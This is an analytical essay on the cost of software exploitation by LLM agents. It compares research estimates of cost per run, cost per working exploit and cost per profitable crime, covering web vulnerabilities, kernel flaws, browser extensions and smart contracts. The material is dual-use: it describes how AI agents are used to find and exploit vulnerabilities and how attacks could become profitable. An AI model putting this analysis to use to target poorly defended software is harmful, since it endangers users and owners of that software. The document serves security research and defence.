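# Do LLM agents make exploitation cheap? The Fang–Kang and Carlini studies

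## What it means for exploitation to be cheap

In computer security, exploitation means using a software defect to make the software do something its owner does not intend. This has traditionally required skilled people, who are expensive. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do some of this work, and since 2024 researchers have tried to estimate what it costs when they do.

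Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign estimated in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) that a program built around OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit a publicly described flaw for $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon University argued that LLMs will change which attacks are profitable. They said software with few users would become worth attacking and criminals could tailor extortion to each victim.

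Neither group claimed that the models of the time could do what experts could not. Daniel Kang, whose group did the Illinois work, said that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do" (quoted in Adams, 2024, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*). One group's claim is about the cost of a working exploit, and the other's is about the profit from a crime. The question is how much a fall in that cost affects the profit.

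### Flaws, exploits and late patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a flaw, and many flaws never lead to one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post from Anthropic (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Carlini and colleagues judged that this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

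A publicly disclosed flaw normally gets an entry, called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The entry has an identifier and a short description, but often leaves out how to exploit the flaw. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly disclosed flaw that remains unpatched on some systems. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the people who could fix it. The Illinois group approximated the zero-day case by withholding the CVE description from GPT-4. This test is looser than a true zero-day because the flaws were already public, though 11 of the 15 had come out after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff.

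A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. It also helps attackers, because it gives them what the Anthropic post calls "a roadmap to the bug". Owners install patches slowly. Verizon's 2026 breach report put the median time to patch a vulnerability fully at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. In 2025, organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists because attackers already use them, down from 38%.

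The security firm Qualys supplied the patching records for that report, and its researcher Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attributes slow patching to the volume of flaws. Organizations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year. But the number of instances of CISA-listed flaws on their systems had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and 35% of instances were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw. Qualys sells products for this problem, so its claim of a structural limit deserves some skepticism. Even so, a one-day flaw is worth an attacker's time when so many instances stay open for weeks.

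### LLM agents and the price of tokens

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before picking the next action. The Illinois agent needed only 91 lines of code. It had a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter, and its average number of actions per run ranged from about 11 to 49, depending on the flaw.

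Model providers charge by the token, which is often a word or part of one. OpenAI sets separate rates for input tokens, which the model reads, output tokens, which it writes, and cached input, which is recently processed text that it can reread at a discount. Agents read far more than they write because web pages and terminal logs are long. An average Illinois run used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens. GPT-4 then cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so a run cost $3.47 for input and $0.05 for output, or $3.52 in total.

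Token prices have since fallen far for some models and hardly at all for others. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for its small model gpt-6-luna, a hundredth of the old GPT-4 price. Its flagship gpt-6-astra costs $10, the same as GPT-4 did, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8. A given level of ability does get cheaper. Carlini and Nasr's group found that GPT-4o mini identified passwords in a collection of emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at under a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

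Agents have also come to use more tokens. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) recorded averages of 1.0 million to 14.5 million tokens per task for agents looking for flaws in open-source projects, roughly three to forty times what an Illinois run used. The task is harder, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to predict the total cost from token prices alone.

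### From flaw to money

A ransomware gang, which encrypts victims' files until they pay, needs a software flaw to exploit. It can search for a new one or pick from the many known flaws in the CVE catalogue. Most of these seem to go unused. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) cite figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that only about 1% of the CVEs of 2025 had confirmed exploitation by the end of that year, though they warn that public records miss some high-end attacks.

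Next the gang must build or obtain an exploit that works on real machines with their other defences switched on. Then the gang must find unpatched systems running the vulnerable software.

Attackers earn nothing from access until they turn it into money, a step called monetization. Ransomware makes this easier because nearly everyone wants their files back and criminals can draw on an established supply of tools. Many gangs now also threaten to publish the files they copied. Even so, 69% of victims in the Verizon data reported not paying, and the median payment was almost $140,000. Finally, the gang has to launder the money, moving it into a form it can spend without the police tracing it. Carlini and colleagues point to Bitcoin as a technology that changed the economics of malware by making illicit transfers easier.

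The gang can also get in without exploiting a flaw, by using stolen passwords, phishing or bribing insiders. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, so a cheaper exploit has to compete with these alternatives, which were already cheap. Exploited flaws accounted for 31% of the known entry points in Verizon's latest breach data, up from 20% the year before.

### Four costs that go by one name

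"Cheap" can refer to at least four quantities. The simplest is the cost per attempt, which is the number of tokens used times the price per token, plus any charge for tools. It is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because it does not depend on whether the attempt works.

Cost per success is the average cost of one run divided by the success rate per run. It depends on the target as well as the model, and it can be much higher than the cost per run. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), an agent system using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 spent $20.91 per case on a benchmark of 869 cases and produced 157 working exploits of the intended flaws, or about $116 per exploit. GPT-5.5 cost $35.43 per case and about $239 per exploit. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports much lower costs, averaging nine cents per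 JavaScript package tested and five cents per valid exploit. The cost per exploit is lower than the cost per package because one package can yield several exploits.

So does the program around the model. In Lu and Chen's tests, two agents used the same model on the same ten tasks. One succeeded on all ten for $8.58 in total, and the other succeeded on five for $49.34, so a success cost 86 cents with one and almost $10 with the other. (Success there meant crashing the program, which is well short of an exploit.)

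Success can be measured per run or over several runs, and headlines tend to report the second figure, which is higher. In the Illinois tests, GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of runs (pass at 1). It exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 86.7%, at least once in five runs (pass at 5). If each run had an independent 40% chance, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). The measured figure is lower because some vulnerabilities are harder than others, and the agent failed on two of them in every run.

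Pass at 5 matters to an attacker because one successful run is enough. Carlini and Nasr's group make a similar point about unreliable models: if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses 10% of the value and keeps the rest. Outside a sandbox, a failed attempt may also alert someone, a risk that neither pass at 5 nor the success rate per run measures. The success rate per run matters for calculating cost, because failed runs also cost money. Five runs at $3.52 cost $17.60, so making five runs against every flaw costs about $20 per flaw exploited. Stopping at the first success would lower that figure. The $8.80 estimate is lower partly because it counts repeated successes against the same flaw separately.

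Cost per new flaw found is a different matter again, since nobody tells the agent where to look. The Anthropic post gives a clear case. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000, and no one could have known beforehand which would succeed. The campaign also turned up "several dozen" other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take that to mean 24 to 48 and arrive at a ceiling of $417 to $833 per finding, before anyone has checked them. Their formula puts the checking in:

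cost per validated finding = (cost of generating reports + cost of validating them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine vulnerabilities)

The last term can be small even when the model makes no mistakes. An earlier Anthropic model produced 112 reports about the Firefox browser. According to Carlini and colleagues in the 2026 post, all of them described real bugs, but only 22 counted as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that if an expert spends between half an hour and two hours on each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, validation adds $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The hours are assumed for illustration, but the estimate puts the cost of human checking on the same scale as the model bill.

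The last measure, cost per profitable crime, is the cost of the whole attack chain divided by the number of victims who pay. An exploit can work in a laboratory without producing any paying victims. Pesoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in all, produced two crude Firefox exploits, or about $2,000 per success. But the test environment had security features removed, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped both exploits in ordinary use.

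### How one cost can collapse and another stay put

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a gang uses an LLM agent to attack 1,000 exposed systems through a publicly known flaw. One run in ten succeeds, giving 100 break-ins, and five victims pay the gang.

| | Runs at $5 | Runs at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agent runs | $5,000 | $50 |
| Locating and reaching systems | $10,000 | $10,000 |
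| Sorting through break-ins, making demands, negotiating | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Laundering | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $95,050 |
| Agent cost per successful break-in | $50 | $0.50 |
| Total cost per paying victim | $20,000 | $19,010 |

The cost per attempt and the cost per success have both fallen a hundredfold, but the cost per profitable crime has fallen by only 5%. In general, if agent runs make up a share *s* of the total cost and their price drops by a factor of *k*, the total cost drops by a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*). With *s* at 5%, even free runs would save only 5%. Making more attempts would help only partly, at best. The old $5,000 would now buy 100,000 runs and perhaps 10,000 break-ins, but turning each break-in into money takes $600 worth of somebody's time, and the gang would have to find people to do that work.

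The example's weakness is that it holds the other rows fixed. If models also did nine-tenths of the sorting and negotiating, that row would fall to $6,000 and the cost per paying victim to $8,210. Carlini and colleagues expect something close to this, and they also expect victims to pay more when the threat is tailored to them. So the disagreement is mostly about the lower rows of the table, and we can't resolve it by knowing the price of an exploit.

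Fang and colleagues at Illinois measured the top row. They counted tokens and judged by hand whether each exploit had worked, then calculated a cost per attempt and a cost per success. They ran the tests in a sandbox, on copies of open-source software that they had managed to get running, with no defender watching and no victim to take money from. They did not estimate what any of the exploits would earn.

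Carlini and Nasr's group reasoned about the whole table with a simple equation for an attack's profit, and measured parts of it. They spent $270 having a model look for new flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions, not counting the labour of the people who checked the 54 flagged cases by hand. They also estimated the cost of some of the work that follows a break-in. A model could navigate a bank's website in a test for about $3, while having their most capable model search half a million company emails for blackmail material would cost several thousand dollars. They said several of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025.

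## What it costs an agent to produce one working exploit

The $8.80 estimate is based on the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues tested. Most were in websites and web applications, but others were in software such as a Python package and a program for running containers, the isolated environments in which much server software runs.

GPT-4 was the only model that exploited any of the flaws. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models (ones anybody can download and run) exploited none. Two free vulnerability scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, although the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws. GPT-4 never exploited two of the flaws. One was in a web application whose menus it could not navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

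The $8.80 figure is the cost of exploiting a flaw that somebody else has already found and described. When the researchers withheld the descriptions and gave GPT-4 five attempts at each of the 15 flaws, it correctly identified five but exploited only one of those, a pass at 5 of 7%. Fang and colleagues gave no cost for this version of the test, but the agent took about as many actions per run as before (21.3 against 24.3), so a run presumably cost about the same. Since the agent exploited one flaw, it succeeded in between one and five of the 75 runs, which would put the cost at roughly $53 to $264 per success.

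### Three estimates from one group

The Illinois group made two similar estimates in the same year. In February, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 sandboxed websites that the group had built with deliberate flaws, without telling it which flaw to look for. Later, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explored the site, and a manager passed the work to six other agents, most of which specialized in one kind of attack.

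In each case the researchers compared the agent's cost per success with the cost of an expert paid $50 an hour.

| | Website study | One-day study | Team study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw given? | No | Yes | No |
| Cost per run | $4.19 | $3.52 | $4.39 |
| Success rate per run | 42.7% | 40% | 18% |
| Cost per success | $9.81 | $8.80 | $24.39 |
| Human time assumed | 100 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
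| Human cost | about $80 | $25 | $75 |

The team study's numbers changed between versions. An earlier version reported a success rate of 33.3% per run in its results but used 18% in its cost section. At 33.3%, a success would have cost about $13. The later version covers 14 vulnerabilities instead of 15 and reports a pass-at-5 rate of 42% instead of 53%, but it keeps the 18% figure.

The website study is weak in a different way, because its $4.19 is an average over only five runs. The study also includes the group's only test outside a sandbox. The researchers picked about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained, and GPT-4 found a flaw in one of them, a site that held no personal information. At $4.19 a run, testing 50 sites once each would cost about $210, which is over twenty times the cost per flaw estimated from the sandbox results.

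### Checking the inputs

Fang and colleagues said their figures were rough and meant only to show trends. Changing some of the inputs could change the answer.

The agent's cost advantage depends partly on its success rate. At $3.52 a run, the agent becomes more expensive than the $25 expert if it succeeds in fewer than about 14% of runs (3.52 ÷ 25). GPT-4 succeeded well above that rate on these 15 flaws, but its advantage would shrink if it did even slightly worse on others. At a 20% success rate, for example, each exploit would cost $17.60.

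To work out an expert's time for the website study, the researchers did several of the hacks themselves, estimated that checking a site for one kind of flaw took 20 minutes, and allowed for five attempts. For the one-day study, they assumed that an expert would need 30 minutes per flaw and did not describe any measurement. They also counted the cost of the agent's failed runs but assumed that the expert never fails.

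Other evidence suggests that half an hour is too short, and a longer estimate would make the agent look better. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) needed 5 to 24 person-hours to set up each vulnerable application and reproduce an exploit for it in *CVE-Bench*, a larger test from the same group. At $50 an hour, that is $250 to $1,200. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, cite an older project in which people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours each. Both figures include setting up the software, and an attacker can skip at least some of that if the target is already running. They make it hard to believe that 30 minutes is typical, but they aren't a fair replacement for it.

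The agent's cost also excludes the human labour of writing the agent, installing the vulnerable software and checking the results. If that work took about eight minutes per run at the expert's hourly rate, the cost per success would reach $25 and the agent would no longer be cheaper than the expert. A criminal would probably do less checking than a researcher, because a successful break-in is often obvious.

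The $8.80 figure also depends on which flaws the researchers tested. It includes GPT-4's failed runs on the two flaws it never exploited, but it excludes closed-source products and flaws the researchers dropped because the software would not install or the CVE description was too vague. Anyone working through the whole CVE catalogue would encounter many such products and flaws.

### Were the exploits already public?

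Ten days after the one-day study, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) published its best-known criticism, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the official US vulnerability database linked to each of them. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had probably found and used these exploits. Rohlf considered this helpful automation, but not the "emergent capability" (an ability that appears in larger models and is absent in smaller ones) that Fang and colleagues had suggested. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the CVE description for one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

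Nobody outside the group could check what the agent had done, because the researchers had not released their code, their prompts or the model's outputs. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security firm Eclypsium, told the news site The Stack that the paper "shows no real evidence".

In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) had similarly complained that the researchers behind the earlier work did not compare GPT-4 with existing tools such as sqlmap, which has long automated a common kind of attack on databases. A free tool that does the same job is much harder to beat on cost than an expert at $50 an hour.

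Shanchieh Yang, director of research at the Rochester Institute of Technology's Global Cybersecurity Institute, worried more about generalization. Yang told Gregory (2024) that the 87% might be an overstatement, since results depend on the kind of system attacked and how many times the agent tries. Yang would have rejected the claim as a reviewer for "too much generalization".

The researchers did not publish their prompts because OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to, but they offered to share them on request. Withholding the prompts still makes the result harder to check. In the team study, the researchers made sure the agents did not look up the flaws, through search engines or otherwise. This removes Rohlf's main objection for that study, but not for the $8.80 figure, because they did not repeat the original 15 tests without web search.

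Henke (2025) objected in *AutoPentest* that the researchers in the team study had put the official CVE descriptions in their prompts, which would undermine the claim that the agents were working on unknown flaws. The team study doesn't support this. It describes one agent that received the descriptions, and that agent was included for comparison, as an upper bound on performance. In the example runs, the planning agent gave two specialists generic instructions and directed a third to the site's admin pages, a focus it drew from the earlier attempts. The confusion may come from the researchers' statement that they collected documents for "the specific vulnerability at hand". They probably meant a type of flaw, since they gave each specialist a fixed set of five or six documents. The prompts would settle the question, but they are unpublished.

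If Rohlf is right that GPT-4 mostly reused public exploits, the agent still costs the same to run, and a copied exploit is as useful as an original one to an attacker who wants to get into an unpatched server. But a person can also copy a few lines from a web page in less than half an hour, and an ordinary script can then run them against any number of machines without a language model. Rohlf warned that we should not "confuse things AI can do with things we can only ...".

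The agent is worth paying for when the public exploit doesn't quite fit the target, or when there isn't one. Ullah and colleagues measured how the cost changes when the agent has less information. Their system, CVE-GENIE, is a team of agents that reads a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software, and writes an exploit and a second program to verify that it works. For one flaw in a Python library, the system spent $0.67 when it had the patch but no published exploit. With only the short CVE description, it took two rounds and $4.50. Of 15 flaws that the system could reliably reproduce with full information, it reproduced 11 without the security advisories, which often contain exploits, and nine with only the descriptions.

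Public exploits therefore make an agent's work cheaper, but by 2025 agents no longer depended on them. In a larger test, CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 flaws, 231 of which had no public proof of concept. All the flaws were too recent to have been in the training data of the models it used. Rohlf's criticism was fair given the evidence in April 2024, but it does not apply to these later results.

### What larger samples found

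Kang came to share the worry about generalization. In a talk on *CVE-Bench*, Kang (2025) asked whether AI could really exploit 60% of vulnerabilities in the wild, as earlier tests might suggest, and said the answer depended on whether the test sets were representative. To reduce the bias, Zhu and colleagues took critical-severity vulnerabilities published in a fixed six-week period of 2024. They still had to limit the set to open-source web applications they could reproduce, which left 40 vulnerabilities.

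Success rates fell far below 87%. According to the results section, the best agents, using GPT-4o and five attempts per flaw, exploited 13% of the flaws without descriptions and 25% with them. But the paper's introduction gives 13% as the rate with descriptions, and Kang's talk gave about 10% without descriptions and 15% with them, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight outcomes, such as taking the site offline or logging in as its administrator, even if it did not use the flaw the researchers had in mind. In one test, the agent ignored the flaw in the description and got in through an easier one in the login form. That would still serve an attacker, but it means the score does not strictly measure the ability to exploit a given CVE.

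A run cost between $0.60 and $1.70, less than half of what it had cost with GPT-4, but the lower success rate on a more representative sample of flaws cancelled the saving. When given descriptions of the flaws, the two stronger agents cost $1.00 and $1.70 per run. At five tries per flaw, with a quarter of the flaws exploited, that comes to $20 to $34 per exploited flaw. The same calculation for the 2024 one-day study gives about $20.

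Models have improved a lot since. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on a newer version of CVE-Bench in *CyberEvolver*. Given descriptions of the flaws, a simple agent succeeded in 16% to 26% of runs, depending on the model. They also built an agent that revises its own instructions and tools after each failure. With up to 16 attempts per flaw, it exploited as many as 45% of the flaws. In April 2024, open-weight models had scored zero on a set of flaws that was probably easier. The security firm Forescout found that half of the models it tried in 2026 could write working exploits on their own, whereas a year earlier 93% had failed at exploit development.

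### Triggering a flaw and using it

Later studies report costs at or below the Illinois figures, but they define success differently. Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE on 841 flaws and reproduced 51% of them, at an average of $2.77 per CVE. That cost includes rebuilding the vulnerable software, which the Illinois estimate leaves out. In an earlier trial, successes cost about $2 and failures up to $4, so the $2.77 is probably an average over successes and failures. If so, each reproduced flaw cost about $5.40.

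This average combines kinds of software with very different results. The system reproduced 73% of the flaws in code libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. Ullah and colleagues also stopped work on any flaw that reached $5 or 45 minutes, which lowers the average and means we don't know what the harder half would have cost.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a much harder target, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones. The agent had no internet access and received only the patch for each of 100 flaws that security researchers had already shown to be exploitable. The stronger of two OpenAI models reproduced 56 of the flaws at an average of $4.02 per case, and the weaker model reproduced 47 at $4.66. Since both averages include failures, the cost per flaw reproduced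 was about $7.20 for the stronger model and $9.90 for the weaker one. About 65% of the stronger model's total cost went on the cases it failed.

A success cost roughly $5 to $10 in each of these studies, as it had in the one-day study of 2024, while the targets went from small web applications to the Linux kernel. In the kernel study, the $7 figure is for making the kernel crash, which Pu and colleagues counted as a success. They also built the kernel with a checking tool that catches memory errors at once. An attacker can use a crash to take a machine offline, but to take control of it, the attacker has to turn the memory error into a reliable way of running commands with full privileges on a normal system without the checking tool. Pu and colleagues describe reproducing the flaw as a prerequisite for developing an exploit.

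CVE-GENIE's successful exploits vary in severity. One did real damage by deleting a dataset from a server without permission. Another made a text-processing library fail on deeply nested input, which is a nuisance at most.

There are signs that agents can now turn crashes into exploits too. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from spring 2026, describes agents that improve a crash step by step until they have a complete exploit chain, getting past defences that used to slow human experts down. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), predicted in April that coding agents would change "both the practice and the economics of exploit development" within months.

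Usable exploits cost more than $8.80. In the 2026 DoGNAVY-Exploit tests, the two systems cost about $116 and $239 per working exploit. An expert charging $50 an hour would have to finish in under two hours and 20 minutes to cost less than the cheaper system, or in under five hours to cost less than the other. Zhu and colleagues' manual work took at least five hours per flaw, including set-up, and skilled exploit developers may well charge more than $50 an hour. The comparison is loose because the flaws were different, but it suggests that the Illinois group was right that agents can be cheaper than experts, though neither $8.80 nor $25 is a good guide to the cost of a serious exploit.

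## Whether little-used software becomes worth attacking

Before anyone can find a flaw in a program, they have to understand how the program works, and this takes about as long whether it has a thousand users or a million. Carlini and colleagues built their 2025 argument about the long tail, the very many programs with few users each, on this fixed cost. Their value equation adapts one from a ransomware model by Laszka and colleagues:

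value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that an attacker expects to earn an average of 20 cents per user of a program, including the many who never pay anything. A program with 500 users would bring in $100. The attacker would lose $900 if finding the flaw and building the exploit cost $1,000, but would make $90 if it cost $10. The lower cost reduces the number of users needed to break even from 5,000 to 50.

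Popular programs are harder to attack, but the difficulty grows more slowly than the number of users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Human attackers therefore get a better return from attacking popular programs.

Carlini and colleagues expect LLMs to change this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

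1. Little-used programs are poorly defended. Honest researchers rarely examine them, because the work earns little money or recognition.
2. Attackers rarely examine them either, because a human search costs more than so few victims can repay.
3. Models can already find easy flaws cheaply.
4. The price of a given level of model ability keeps falling.
5. Attackers will therefore move into the long tail.

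Models could make little-used software worth attacking without being better than experts, as long as some programs are unprofitable for a person to attack but profitable to attack with a model. Those programs will still have the flaws that nobody bothered to look for. The argument also assumes that attackers can reach the users cheaply and that developers won't run the same search first.

### The Chrome extension test

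Carlini and colleagues tested the search step on 200 randomly chosen Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Extensions are easy for a model to search because their source code is available and often short enough to read at once. The researchers gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and asked it to write a bug report for any flaw it found.

The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked them all by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, three of them high-severity. Running the model cost $270 for the whole search, or $1.35 per extension searched, about $14 per confirmed flaw and $90 per high-severity flaw.

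The $90 covers a bug report but not a working exploit. The researchers first asked the model to build exploits too, but it couldn't. Testing an exploit often meant creating social media accounts or taking other real-world actions, which models did slowly and had been trained to refuse.

The $90 also excludes the cost of checking the reports. If each report took half an hour to check, at the $50 an hour that the Illinois group assumed for an expert, checking would add $1,350 in total and raise the cost to $540 per high-severity flaw. An attacker who checked only the 13 reports in the high-severity categories would spend about $200 per high-severity flaw.

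Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was very unlikely to be profitable yet. They noted that companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for a flaw of the same general kind, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a page someone else is viewing. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because $90 is less than $501 and the bounty a company pays an honest finder may be far less than a criminal could earn.

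The comparison must also scale a flaw's value by the number of users. If a flaw is worth $501 in a product with a million users, it is worth about 50 cents in one with 1,000. Even a criminal who could earn ten times the bounty would make about $5. This scaling is crude, but it supports their conclusion. To recover $90 from an extension with 1,000 users, an attacker would need 9 cents per user, before paying anyone to check the report or build the exploit.

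Reaching the users can also cost money. One of the flaws was in an extension that describes images. An attacker could exploit it only if a user came across a malicious image and asked for a description, which is unlikely to happen often when the extension has fewer than 1,000 users. Another extension, however, fetched its settings from a web domain whose registration had expired, so anyone who bought the domain could have reached every user at once. In the invented example above, spending $100 to reach the 500 users would turn the $90 profit into a $10 loss.

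### What false reports cost

Of the 54 reports, 35 (65%) were false. Carlini and colleagues argued that errors matter little to an attacker, but they had in mind failure rates of 1% or 10% and assumed that a failed attempt costs almost nothing. That assumption is reasonable if software can try each exploit and discard the failures, but not if a person has to read every report. Carlini and colleagues expected models to take over the checking eventually.

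By 2026 models could do much of the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* describes agents built on OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini that look for suspicious code in packages, which are pieces of JavaScript code that developers reuse in their own programs. The agents then write an exploit and run it, and separate software checks whether it had a concrete effect, such as reading a planted file. The agents produced valid exploits for 433 of 517 packages known to be vulnerable.

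The agents did less well on 260 packages from December 2025 that nobody had labelled in advance. The automatic check confirmed exploits for 84 of them, but only 36 held up under the researchers' review. Some exploits worked only because the agent had replaced part of the surrounding system with its own version. Others used internal code that an outsider couldn't reach. Only six of 37 held up for a type of flaw that lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder. The researchers chose to judge strictly, so some of the rejected flaws may be real.

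At the study's average of nine cents per package, these 260 would have cost about $23, or 64 cents per flaw that held up. The study's overall figure of five cents per exploit is lower because most of its packages were already known to be vulnerable. Still, 64 cents per flaw is good evidence that models can search cheaply for easy flaws.

The study is weaker evidence that the flaws are worth exploiting. A flaw in a package usually matters only if an application passes it input from outside. The study also used a private collection of packages with known weaknesses but no CVEs. Some had no CVE because few people downloaded them, and others because their developers thought the application should check the input.

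### Smart contracts, where flaws have a price

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one can take the money directly, so researchers can measure what the flaw is worth by running the exploit on a copy of the blockchain. The attacker doesn't have to find victims or persuade them to pay, which makes smart contracts an unusually favourable case for the long-tail argument.

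In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two new flaws and built exploits that took $3,694 in simulation. On average, each exploit cost $1,738 and took $1,847, for a profit of $109. If the agent had missed either flaw, the search would have lost money.

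Xiao and colleagues also filtered the contracts before searching them. They started with 9.4 million and kept those that used a common token standard and had recent trades, published code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Without the $1,000 condition, they would have had 23,500 contracts to search, at a cost of about $28,700. They expect attackers to filter better and so spend less.

Their other results suggest that attackers would choose targets more for the money they hold than for their obscurity. In a separate test on contracts that real attackers had exploited, two of 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the value that agents could take. Revenue depended mainly on how much the contract held and had no meaningful relationship with how complex the exploit was.

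Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compared what attackers and defenders need to break even. In their model both sides use the same agent, and each has an even chance of finding a given flaw first. The attacker takes the full value of the exploit, and the defender earns a bounty. The expected profit per scan is:

attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

If 0.1% of contracts are vulnerable, a scan costs $3, and the bounty is 10% of an exploit's value, attackers break even when an exploit is worth $6,000 and defenders when it is worth $60,000.

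The tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed 10% bounty, so it applies only to defenders who work for bounties. An owner who scans a contract before launching it isn't racing an attacker and protects the full value. If an attacker would otherwise be certain to exploit any flaw, the owner breaks even at $3,000 (c/ρ), half the attacker's figure. Gervais and Zhou also left out the cost of human checking, and their $3 figure is slightly low because runs with the model they had in mind averaged $3.59.

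Competition would also hurt attackers. If rivals had reached half of the flaws first in the GPT-5 search, each exploit would have cost $3,476 and earned $1,847. Such rivals did exist, as an attacker independently used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. An anonymous benevolent hacker rescued the money exposed by the other flaw.

Falling model prices don't remove every cost of searching either. In Gervais and Zhou's tests on contracts that attackers had already exploited, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost 3 cents per run and succeeded 15% of the time, while OpenAI's o3-pro cost $3.59 and succeeded 54% of the time. If one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable and these rates carry over, finding an exploit costs about $200 with Flash and $6,600 with o3-pro. Elsewhere in their paper, Gervais and Zhou allow $3 per contract for overhead. Adding this raises the costs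 to about $19,800 and $12,200, so o3-pro becomes cheaper per exploit.

### Popular software in 2026

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that models were "not yet good at finding novel zero-day exploits" in popular software. This was out of date by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company initially gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could start securing important software before similar models became widely available.

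Carlini and colleagues report in the 2026 Anthropic post that Mythos Preview could find and exploit new flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. Mythos Preview also produced 181 exploits in the Firefox experiment, where an earlier model had produced only two. Both models were tested without some of the browser's defences.

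The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and called it "a step up over previous frontier models". The model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, separates building exploits from finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

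The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came more from making fewer false reports and judging severity better.

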